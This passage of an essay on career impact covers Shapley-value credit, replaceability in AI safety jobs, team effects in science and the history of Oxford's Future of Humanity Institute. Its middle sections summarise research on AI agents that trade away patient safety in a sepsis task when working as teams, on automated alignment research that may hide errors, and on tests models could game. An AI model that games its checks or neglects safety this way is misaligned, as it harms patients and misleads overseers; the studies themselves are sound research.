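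Sempere also argues that counterfactual credit leads to bad choices. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they fund the big project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because it would have failed without either of them. Each would have a counterfactual impact of only 10 from a separate project, so two people who maximise counterfactual impact may choose the big one and produce 15 in total instead of 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the big project and 10 for a separate one, so maximising Shapley value would lead them to fund the separate projects.

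The same method can divide credit for a job between the organisation that created it and the people who apply. Suppose a post would produce 100 units of work, and seven equally good applicants would otherwise do nothing. Any one applicant has a counterfactual impact of zero. The organisation adds 100 units unless it arrives first among the eight parties, which happens in one-eighth of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 87.5. The applicants share the other 12.5, or about 1.8 each. Sempere's own figures, 85.7 and 2.4, are correct for six applicants. With a single applicant, the organisation and the applicant get 50 each.

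A fair share of the credit may be the wrong guide to a decision. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the big project and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 by completing it, or 10 by funding something else. If she compared her 7.5 share of the big project with the 10, she would choose the other option and add 5 less. A commenter on *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* objects more generally that Shapley values give the wrong answer when other people's decisions are already fixed. Derek Parfit had made a similar case against counting shares of a joint result.

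Defenders reply that Bob's payment should then count as part of Alice's circumstances, leaving only Alice with a decision to make. With one decision-maker, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. This answers the objection, but only by accepting the counterfactual answer the critics wanted. The more interesting dispute is over how often other people's decisions are fixed. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism* argues that large funders deal with each other year after year, so a funder that always waits to see what others will pay for teaches them to wait too.

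The post's main example is the race for a Covid vaccine. If three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success and two are certain to try, the third makes the difference only when the other two fail and it succeeds, which has a 12.5% chance. In the discussion, a reader valued a vaccine at 8 and put the cost of each attempt at 2.

| Teams that try | Chance of a vaccine | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
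|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

A third team adds 1 and costs 2, so it should stay out if the other two have committed. But if all three teams reason this way, nobody makes a vaccine. Using Shapley values leads to a different mistake. If all three teams try, the net benefit is 1 and each team's share is one third. That is better than nothing, so all three try, even though the net benefit would be 2 with only two teams. A defender of Shapley values answered that each team should also compare its share with what it could achieve elsewhere. In practice, the teams would do best to talk and agree that one or two will go ahead.

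The Shapley value also depends on what we count as one member. In another of Sempere's examples, a government builds a vaccination system and a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more people. The charity's share is 250,000 if the government counts as one member, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, even though nobody has done anything differently. Calculating the value for a group of twenty would also mean guessing what each of over a million possible combinations of members could have achieved.

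The counterfactual question is the right one for a person choosing a job, provided they ask honestly how others will respond. Shapley values are more useful for judging past work, where a funder wants to reward everyone who was needed without paying for the same result twice.

### Which people are hard to replace

An April 2026 review of the AI safety job market, based on about three years of posts and documents on hiring, describes plenty of junior researchers and few people to supervise them. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet senior researchers who can guide the 2,000 to 2,500 people due to finish in 2026 are scarce. Research managers are especially hard to find, as are heads of operations, who run an organisation's hiring, finances and contracts. Employers may receive hundreds of applications for a generalist post and still not find anyone they want.

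These shortages are linked. A new researcher needs someone to suggest problems and notice mistakes, so organisations without enough supervisors hire only juniors who can already work alone, and turn away others who would have learned quickly. A research manager can provide that supervision without being an outstanding researcher. A nonprofit whose director spends the week on payroll and visas can't take on five more people, however good the applicants are.

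Suppose four researchers would each produce 10 units of work a year, but only if their organisation has a head of operations. If it can't find anyone else for that role, the head has a counterfactual impact of 40 units. Each researcher has an impact of 10 if irreplaceable, and close to zero if an equally good applicant is available. If all five people were irreplaceable, the Shapley values would be 20 for the head and 5 for each researcher. This is O-ring production with one role that is hard to fill. A competent administrator may therefore add more than a better-known scientist, as long as the organisation has useful research to do.

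A low acceptance rate, such as 3%, is weaker evidence that members are hard to replace than it seems. Those accepted may be exceptional, or selectors with a few minutes for each application may have chosen them from a much larger group who would have done as well. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that selectors see a sharp drop in quality below their cut-off, though they might be wrong.

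The evidence on shortages is thin. The acceptance rates come from the reviewer's own unpublished research, and some of the material on operations comes from five unpublished interviews. The reviewer had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, including MATS, which runs one of the best-known research fellowships. The most thorough public source on governance jobs dates from 2023. Employers who can't fill a vacancy are also more likely than others to write about hiring. The shortage of senior people appears in several kinds of role, which makes it more believable, but nobody has measured its size.

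It would help to know what employers would give up to keep a particular person. The nearest recent evidence is a 2024 survey connected with the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Respondents expected leadership and strategy skills to be the most valuable to recruit. That fits the review, but the survey covers the whole movement and ranks skills without estimating the value of a hire. Even a sum of money would need careful interpretation, because an employer asked what it would take to part with its research manager might include the cost of a year's search and would probably leave out the good the manager could do elsewhere.

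### When the runner-up is an AI model

For some research work, the next-best candidate is now an AI system. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results.

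For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on an idea. They covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had worked for 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one human idea cost up to $1,200.

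The contest was uneven because the agents could test a method and improve it, while the humans submitted one idea and never saw a result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours them because some high scores are luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest as a direct comparison. In another experiment, more relevant to replaceability, they started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so on this task an experienced researcher's suggestion added nothing measurable. Earlier human research may still have mattered a great deal, since a single run without the literature review closed 21% of the gap to a perfect safety score instead of 29%.

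All of this work had a score to aim for, but much safety research doesn't, so someone has to judge whether a proposal is worth months of effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make that judgement, using 92 pairs of research proposals. Experienced researchers had chosen the better proposal in each pair, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time.

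That gap is weaker evidence for human judgement than it looks. Each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The human labels came from researchers who had discussed their disagreements in pairs, and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements those researchers felt strongly about. Before any discussion, agreement was 53%, barely better than chance. When a reader of *TASTE* objected that the models had no such discussion, a co-author conceded that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers who had talked. The gap may therefore reflect the value of talking to a colleague as much as the difference between people and machines.

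Two later benchmarks point in different directions:

- Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to design a series of experiments on eight machine-learning problems, each with a measurable score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same result, at about a thirtieth of the cost.
- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers that people went on to publish. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which were which, rated the AI proposals furthest behind on their expected chance of success.

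How easily a researcher can be replaced seems to depend mainly on how easily their results can be checked. A model that can run an experiment and see the score is already a cheap substitute for many researchers, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' advantage in computing time had been doubling about every three months. Where results are hard to check, replacing the researcher carries an extra risk. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, which could lead a company to trust an unsafe model. A person who can find such errors is much harder to replace than one who can suggest the next training method.

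This changes the advice for someone entering the field. Proposing fixes for a well-measured failure was skilled work a few years ago, but now, if one person doesn't do it, AI agents can at very low cost. Deciding which failures to measure and building tests that a model can't easily game are still more valuable, because the agents can't start without them, though nobody knows how long that will last.

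### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Replaceability can also be used to excuse taking a harmful job, which seems to make no difference if the next candidate would do the same harm. 80,000 Hours used this argument as a partial defence of such jobs in its early days, but withdrew it in 2015. One reason was that an act can be wrong even if someone else would otherwise do it, just as it is wrong to shoot a person whom a hitman is about to shoot. MacAskill had also discussed similar objections based on harm and personal integrity.

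"Someone else would do it anyway" is often a poor excuse even when it is true, because the replacement may be less skilled, ask for more money or start later, and each of these reduces the harm. People also tend to apply the argument to the harm their work does but not to its benefits. An engineer who says that a rival would have written the dangerous part of a system must admit that the rival would probably have written the useful part as well.

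When many people could each do the same damage, counterfactual reasoning can imply that nobody is responsible. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a harmful AI model. The first release does all the damage, and it would still have happened without any one of them, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero. The Shapley value instead assigns each person a tenth of the blame.

AI companies and policymakers use a version of this reasoning, called "marginal risk", when they ask how much danger a new model adds, given the models that other companies have already built or soon will. A critic of this approach argues that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. The critic also points out that if ten companies may each increase the risk by 1% a month, measured against what the others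 have done, the total can rise by about 10% a month without any company breaking the rule.

A reply to the critic shows how small the marginal figure can be even when the danger is enormous. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system. The first one built decides what happens to everyone, and has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The chance of catastrophe is then

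$$(1 - 0.2^3) \times 0.9 = 89.3\%$$

With two developers, the risk is 86.4%. Each company can therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by less than 3 percentage points, even though all three stopping would reduce it by 89. The smaller figure is the right one for a company that can't influence the others, but not for a regulator who can stop all three or for companies that could reach an agreement.

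Marginal risk is a reasonable measure for some narrower decisions. If a dangerous recipe is already in every library, a model that repeats it adds little risk, and restricting the model would do little good. But a rival's future system is only a prediction, and the company's own conduct may help bring that system about.

Many people who build frontier AI would say they rely on a different argument, that a good outcome is more likely with their company than with the rival that would take its place. This argument is better because it compares the company with its replacement, as the table compared Ana with Ben. But as with Anthropic's delay, it depends on the company's own estimate of how much safer it is, and on whether its presence makes the rival hurry.

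## Do good teams make their members more effective?

In the first post, Ana did 10 units of work whoever her colleagues were. In practice, colleagues suggest problems, catch mistakes and pass on methods. If good colleagues raise each other's output, a person's impact includes part of what the people around them achieve, so the choice of team matters as well as the choice of job.

Ordinary careers are a poor test of whether good teams make their members more effective. Good scientists look for jobs near other good scientists, and strong departments hire strong people, so the members of a strong team might have done just as well anywhere. Economists have therefore looked for scientists who lost a colleague for reasons unrelated to their own work.

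### Losing a colleague

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studies scientists whose eminent collaborators died suddenly. From a list of 10,349 elite American life scientists, the economists picked out 112 who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. These 112 had written papers with 5,267 other members of US medical schools. The economists matched nearly every coauthor with a similar scientist whose own eminent collaborator was still alive, and compared the two over time.

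After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often other researchers cite its journal. The fall took three or four years to show clearly, and output showed no sign of recovering. Papers that the coauthors wrote without the star also fell, by about 5%, so the loss of joint papers explains only part of the decline.

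The average star had 47 of these coauthors, so an 8% loss across them was about as large as if nearly four had stopped publishing altogether. Comparing the star only with a replacement would leave out this loss.

Losing the star's ideas seems to explain the coauthors' decline better than losing access to money. Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the quarter of coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17% of their output, while the others lost about 6.5%, whereas coauthors of stars who sat on grant panels fared no worse than the rest. Working at the same institution as the star made no measurable difference, although universities may have helped the local colleagues.

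A much larger loss in Germany had no measurable effect on the colleagues left behind. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians, including some of the best in the world. The losses were very uneven. Göttingen lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians, but no chemists.

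*Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) compares scientists who stayed in departments that had lost people with those in departments that hadn't, over the years 1925 to 1938. Losing colleagues, even outstanding ones, made no difference to how much the remaining scientists published.

This finding of no effect is fairly convincing, even though a real effect is easy to miss, because the most obvious flaws in the comparison would have created a false effect rather than hidden a real one. Staff in the damaged departments faced more teaching and disruption, so their output might well have dropped even if their old colleagues had never helped them. Waldinger also considered whether they had gained by taking over the laboratories of the dismissed, but the results were much the same for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who rarely use laboratories.

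The two studies conflict less than it seems, because the scientists Waldinger studied seldom worked with colleagues at their own university. Only about 4% of the physics papers had two authors from the same university's faculty. In a 2009 draft, Waldinger looked separately at coauthors, wherever they worked, and found that losing one of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The abstract of the published article doesn't repeat these figures, so they deserve less weight than the main result. But they are consistent with the evidence from the American deaths. In both countries, scientists were harmed by losing someone who worked on the same problems, but not by losing someone who only worked nearby.

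The German and American studies still disagree about whether the loss falls mainly on recent collaborators. In the German study, only scientists who had published with the lost colleague in the previous four years became less productive. In the American study, the average pair had last published together nine years before the death, and recent coauthors' productivity fell only slightly more than that of earlier ones. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) also studied the deaths of eminent life scientists, and used publications and citations to measure how close each pair was intellectually. It found that high-quality output fell significantly only among the intellectually closest collaborators.

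The effect of colleagues also depends on career stage. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* found that the quality of the local faculty was very important for PhD students, who didn't yet have a network outside their university, but not for professors. Azoulay and colleagues found that the damage from a star's death shrank with the coauthor's age, and was no longer detectable about 25 years after the coauthor's final degree. Newcomers to AI safety therefore have more reason than established researchers to care who their colleagues are, which makes the shortage of people who can supervise newcomers more harmful.

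A department that loses scientists still loses the work they would have written, even if the remaining staff publish as much as before. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2012) compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. In the short run, losing 10% of its scientific talent lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10% of its facilities.

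### When outsiders move in

The harm to a star's coauthors may also overstate the harm to the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015; final version 2019) looked at 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. A computer program used keywords and wording to identify the narrow subfields around each scientist's recent papers. The economists then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading figure had lived.

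After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published about a fifth less in the star's subfield. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more there, and within five years their extra papers made up for the collaborators' decline. These new papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many of their authors came from other subfields.

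Outsiders probably stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in the field, rather than because the stars controlled grants or journals. After a star died, fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators had influence over funding or publication. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars stay in charge a bit too long, but not that they are bad for science, since the stars had achieved a great deal themselves.

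They also warn against applying the result to fields that are organised differently from the life sciences. For catastrophic risk, the most important difference may be how many outsiders could move into the field. Machine learning has many researchers who could take up a safety problem, and many already have. So few people work on preventing engineered pandemics that if one of their leaders left, there might be nobody in a related field to take up the work.

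### Large teams and small ones

In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers, published over five decades, and 2.1 million patents. Teams were replacing single authors in nearly every field. Teams' papers also attracted more citations than single authors' papers, and the advantage was growing. This doesn't show that adding a colleague improves a given piece of work, because ambitious projects need more people and a paper with more authors has more people to publicise it.

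Citations also give no hint of whether a paper opened a new line of research or extended an old one. Wu, Wang and Evans tried to separate the two in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), which covered 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used the disruption index. To calculate it for a paper $F$, one looks at every later paper that cites either $F$ or anything in $F$'s list of references:

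$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite $F$ but none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite both, and $N_R$ is the number that cite only the references. The index approaches 1 if $F$ has made the older work unnecessary and later authors cite $F$ alone, and −1 if they keep citing $F$ together with its sources. On average, the index fell as teams grew, so many people concluded that small teams produce the radical ideas and large teams work out the details.

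However, the index also depends on how many references the paper has. Suppose 40 later papers cite $F$, 10 of which also cite at least one of its references, and 60 others cite only the references. The index is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. Now suppose $F$ had reported the same discovery but cited more of the earlier literature. The same 40 papers cite $F$, but 25 of them now also cite something on the longer list, and 160 others cite only papers on that list. The index drops to (15 − 25)/200, or −0.05.

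Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli pointed out in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) that reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which pushes the index towards zero. In a follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), they found that the link between team size and disruption was very small, and that it changed direction at eight or more coauthors.

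Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, extended this work using about 47 million papers. Larger teams cite more references, so Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from those teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors. The index then rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new index, which applies the same formula to each reference separately and averages the results. On this measure, single-author papers score 0.19 and papers with ten or more authors score 0.25.

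The new index was tested on six sets of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning work. Given one celebrated paper and one ordinary one, it ranks the celebrated paper higher 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the set. The old index does so 26% to 79% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

This test is weaker than it looks because the new index seems to favour highly cited papers. Few later papers cite both $F$ and any one of its references, so the score depends heavily on whether $F$ has more citations than that reference. Suppose two papers each build on a source with 200 citations, and a tenth of the papers citing each one also cite its source. If one has 1,000 citations and the other has 10, they score 0.73 and 0.04 against their sources, even though both replaced their source equally often among the papers citing them. Celebrated papers are usually highly cited, and larger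 teams get more citations, so citation counts might explain much of the new result.

In a related criticism, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) argue in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index labels work as disruptive when the work really extends earlier ideas. They deny that the original index depends systematically on the length of reference lists, and report that large teams are still more likely to produce strongly developmental work after accounting for that length. Wu was also an author of the 2019 study.

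The two sides also disagree about how long to wait before judging a paper. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, found that larger teams look more disruptive when citations are counted for only five years, but less disruptive when they are counted for ten or more. They argue that work by small teams takes longer to be noticed. But once Huang and Xie equalised the reference lists, larger teams looked more disruptive over every period they tried, from two years to thirty.

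The disruption index is not a good reason to choose or fund a small team, because the direction of the effect of team size is in dispute. Huang and Xie say that their result does not estimate what happens when a team adds an author.

### Who leads and who speaks

Two teams of the same size can work very differently. In *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (2022), Xu, Wu and Evans used 89,575 statements by authors about what they had done on a paper. Some had led, by designing the research and writing it up, and others had supported them, for example by collecting data. The share of leaders is the team's "L-ratio", so a team of ten with two leaders has an L-ratio of 0.2. Xu and colleagues then estimated the ratio for 16.4 million papers without such statements.

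Hierarchical teams produced less novel work than flat teams and more often developed existing ideas. They also increased the output of senior members and decreased that of junior members. The finding about developing ideas depends on the disputed index, and the hierarchy is an estimate for most of the papers. The difference in output is more useful to someone considering a junior post, because the leader's publication record may be a poor guide to how the junior members do.

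Psychologists have studied teamwork more directly by giving groups tasks in a laboratory. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley et al., 2010) describes experiments in which 699 people, in groups of two to five, worked on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on the parts of an intelligence test. Members' individual ability predicted this "collective intelligence" only weakly. Groups did better if their members were good at reading other people's emotions, if they shared the conversation fairly equally, and if they included more women.

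Several researchers doubted this. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from these studies and argued that performance on the different tasks was not related closely enough to show that groups have a single general ability. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart groups of smart people*, ran three new studies with 312 people. Individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences in performance between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women made a group do better.

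*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl et al., 2021), the largest analysis so far, supports the original idea. It combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found a general factor of collective intelligence. How a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so the main support still comes partly from the team that proposed the theory. More importantly, the groups were mostly temporary and did short tasks with clear scores. Researchers on catastrophic risk may spend years together on what turns out to be the wrong question, and being good at short tasks such as brainstorming may not help them notice.

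### When nobody checks

Being in a group can also make people do less. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané had students talk over an intercom, and one of them appeared to have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility, where each person feels less obliged to act because others could.

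If five real listeners each had a 31% chance of reporting the seizure, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^5 = 84\%$$

That is almost the same as the figure for one person alone, so the four extra people would have added almost nothing. This resembles crowding out, but it doesn't require anyone to reason that someone else will pay.

Diffusion of responsibility is a danger in safety work, where failures often fall between two people's jobs. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested it on a safety problem in *Aligning AI Teams*, using AI agents rather than people. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% would have cost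 at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager agent split the work between eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the team's rate was only about 1 and 5 points lower. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap.

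The researchers had another AI model read the agents' records to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three steps were less common with nine agents than with one. Across the five models, they statistically explained most of the gap on the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
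|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points more | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points more (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points more | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points more | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 31.8 points more | 62% |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change anyone's code. Combining a safety lead with a written specification worked most reliably. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

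There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. All the agents were versions of Claude, and the ordinary team's coders couldn't message each other, which encouraged them to stick to their own part. The score also ignores the downsides of the safer programs, even though a program could catch every case simply by treating every patient. On the news task, testing and fixing explained the gap much less well. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that their models are trained to follow instructions closely, so an agent may ignore a problem outside its task out of obedience, while a person might do so out of embarrassment or because they assume a colleague is dealing with it.

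Still, this kind of experiment would be hard to run on human teams, which can't build the same program 30 times from scratch. The results are also directly relevant to AI safety research, because teams of AI agents now do some of it.

### What carries over to reducing risk

All the studies of scientists measure success by papers and citations, which are poor measures of reduced risk. A researcher who persuades a laboratory to drop a dangerous experiment may publish nothing. The vaccine scientists who kept quiet about their airborne strain would score worse than the one who mentioned it at a conference. Researchers cite work they find useful, and they can keep citing each other for years even if their whole field is working on the wrong danger.

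If Lin, Li and Wu are right, the disruption index also needs about ten years of citations before it is reliable. Three-quarters of the AI safety papers in the three-conference count date from 2025 or 2026, so a funder who wanted to use the index to choose teams would have to wait until the mid-2030s.

The most useful lesson from the studies of deaths and dismissals is to choose colleagues for the problem they work on. The effect on other people's output appears in both countries and is plausible for any work that depends on ideas. For example, if the American estimate carried over, a leading safety researcher with ten coauthors, each doing 10 units of work a year, might add roughly 8 units through them, nearly as much as the 10 units the researcher might do alone. But the estimate is based on exceptional scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues expected that losing an ordinary coauthor would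 do less damage.

A person who can't find such colleagues at one employer may still find them elsewhere, since established researchers seem to gain little from being in the same building. But people doing sensitive work, such as studying a secret model or a dangerous pathogen, may be unable to discuss it with anyone outside their organisation, and nobody in either study of scientists faced that limit.

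The problem is a better guide to team size than any average over millions of papers. Ten people may do better as several small teams trying different approaches if only the best result counts. But if every part of a system has to work, someone has to be responsible for the whole, because separate teams could each build a good part without the parts working together.

The experiment with AI agents is the only evidence here with safety itself as the outcome. Its main suggestion is easy to try, since any team can name one person to test the finished system and fix its faults. That person may not need unusual talent, but they do need the authority to change other people's work, which only the organisation can give them.

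## Where can research on neglected dangers be housed?

An organisation can only give people authority that it has. A research group inside a university may have its own director, plenty of money and many applicants, and still need another body's permission to hire. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was in this position in its last years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study the biggest questions about humanity's future, including how we might go extinct, and Oxford closed it in 2024. The unilateralist's curse and the three-layer model of defence both came largely from people who worked there.

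*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* is a history of the institute by Sandberg (2024), who worked there from 2006 until it closed. Sandberg is most surprised that the institute started at all. Academic funders like a subject to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and in 2005 the institute's subjects had none of these.

### A three-year project that lasted nineteen

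James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in the university's history, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025). A small part of it funded FHI for three years. This paid for three researchers besides the director, and they had to take on other work to cover costs. They studied the ethics of human enhancement for an EU-funded project and later studied the risk models that insurers share for the reinsurer Amlin. One member complained in an online discussion that FHI lacked unrestricted funding (money that the recipient may spend on any part of its mission) and so had to chase academic grants for less relevant work. The member worried that private donors would then see that work as a reason not to give.

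| Main funders | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| The same school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private donors | £0.76 million | before 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million. The 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, was more than three times that amount. FHI also won a €2 million European grant, and its researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015.

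Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is the best example of what the early money paid for. He began it in 2009 as a book about all the ways humanity might go extinct, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book, which was published in 2014 and became a bestseller. Few academic employers would have let someone spend five years on a subject that most colleagues found odd. FHI hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and started a programme on AI governance in 2017. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors.

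Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse. Its staff looked for a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, drew other people in and then moved on. Several successors grew out of the institute. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. The governance programme left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, and Jade Leung were at the programme's launch. By November 2025, Leung was the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

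FHI's successors might have appeared anyway. Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have invented AI governance, but would have recognised the dangers of AI more slowly and would have even fewer experts now. On this view, FHI mostly made the work happen sooner, which seems plausible, though nobody can say by how many years.

### What each choice bought and cost

Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. This let Bostrom take a chance on unusual people, and Sandberg thinks it put off those who mainly wanted a career. In his personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits that short contracts were also bad for people's careers and hurt the institute badly once it couldn't hire.

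As a rough calculation, suppose the institute has 40 people on short contracts and extends 30% of the contracts each time. Normally, it hires new people for the other 28 places. Without any hiring, 12 people remain after one round of contracts and about 4 after two. The rule that had made room for new people at FHI would empty it in about five years, unless the director extended far more contracts than usual.

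FHI also had very few planning meetings. People met to discuss ideas, often in a room with whiteboards on most of the walls. Sandberg learned what colleagues were thinking about by reading the boards, and a quick calculation there could attract a passer-by and lead to a long collaboration. Waldinger has evidence that established scientists gain little from colleagues in the same building, so these exchanges may have helped less than they seem to have. But many of FHI's researchers were near the start of their careers, when local colleagues seem to matter more.

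The informality worked less well as the institute grew. Sandberg says that an organisation of 40 needs more internal structure than one of four, and that FHI "somewhat failed" to introduce it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, was more critical in a resignation letter in August 2021. According to Ough, who read the letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, made little effort to communicate with staff and put research ahead of relations with the university.

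Tolerance for eccentrics was another deliberate choice. Bostrom wanted to protect clever people from ordinary academic duties, so they did no teaching and, over time, faced less pressure to publish in journals. Sandberg once wrote a paper on what would happen if the Earth turned into blueberries. Researchers could also do more useful work, on AI risk or engineered pandemics, before either subject was respectable. The drawback was that they had little to do with the philosophers who controlled their posts. Bostrom arrived in the afternoon, worked into the small hours and, by all the accounts Ough heard, spent little time dealing with the faculty.

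Sandberg gives much of the credit to FHI's operations staff, who understood what the research was for. The most successful joined the discussions and helped write papers. One had a law degree from Yale and started with the lowest-level office tasks. Another, Tanya Singh, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time. Sandberg sensibly advises hiring curious administrators, but FHI also depended on a few people doing far more than anyone could reasonably ask. When Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of the hours.

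### How it ended

FHI's main problem had been money, but a large part of the £13.3 million grant it received in 2018 remained unspent. Most of its new posts had to go through the Faculty of Philosophy, which had too few administrators to process them, and in 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising funds. This is another case of O-ring production. Money, good applicants and permission to hire were all necessary, so extra money achieved very little without permission.

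Administrative work delayed small grants too. After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's administrators counted the emails they had to read and write before they could use it. There were 308, which they jokingly made into a unit of work called "the Oxford". At five minutes per email, that is more than three working days.

Some delays mattered outside the university. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher, led a project to forecast the spread of Covid during the first wave. He wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave, and a donor offered to fund the work. Ough reports that the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire software engineers from outside, and the extension never happened. A group that studies pandemics may need to hire engineers within a few weeks, but a philosophy faculty that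 normally fills permanent posts has little reason to be able to do so.

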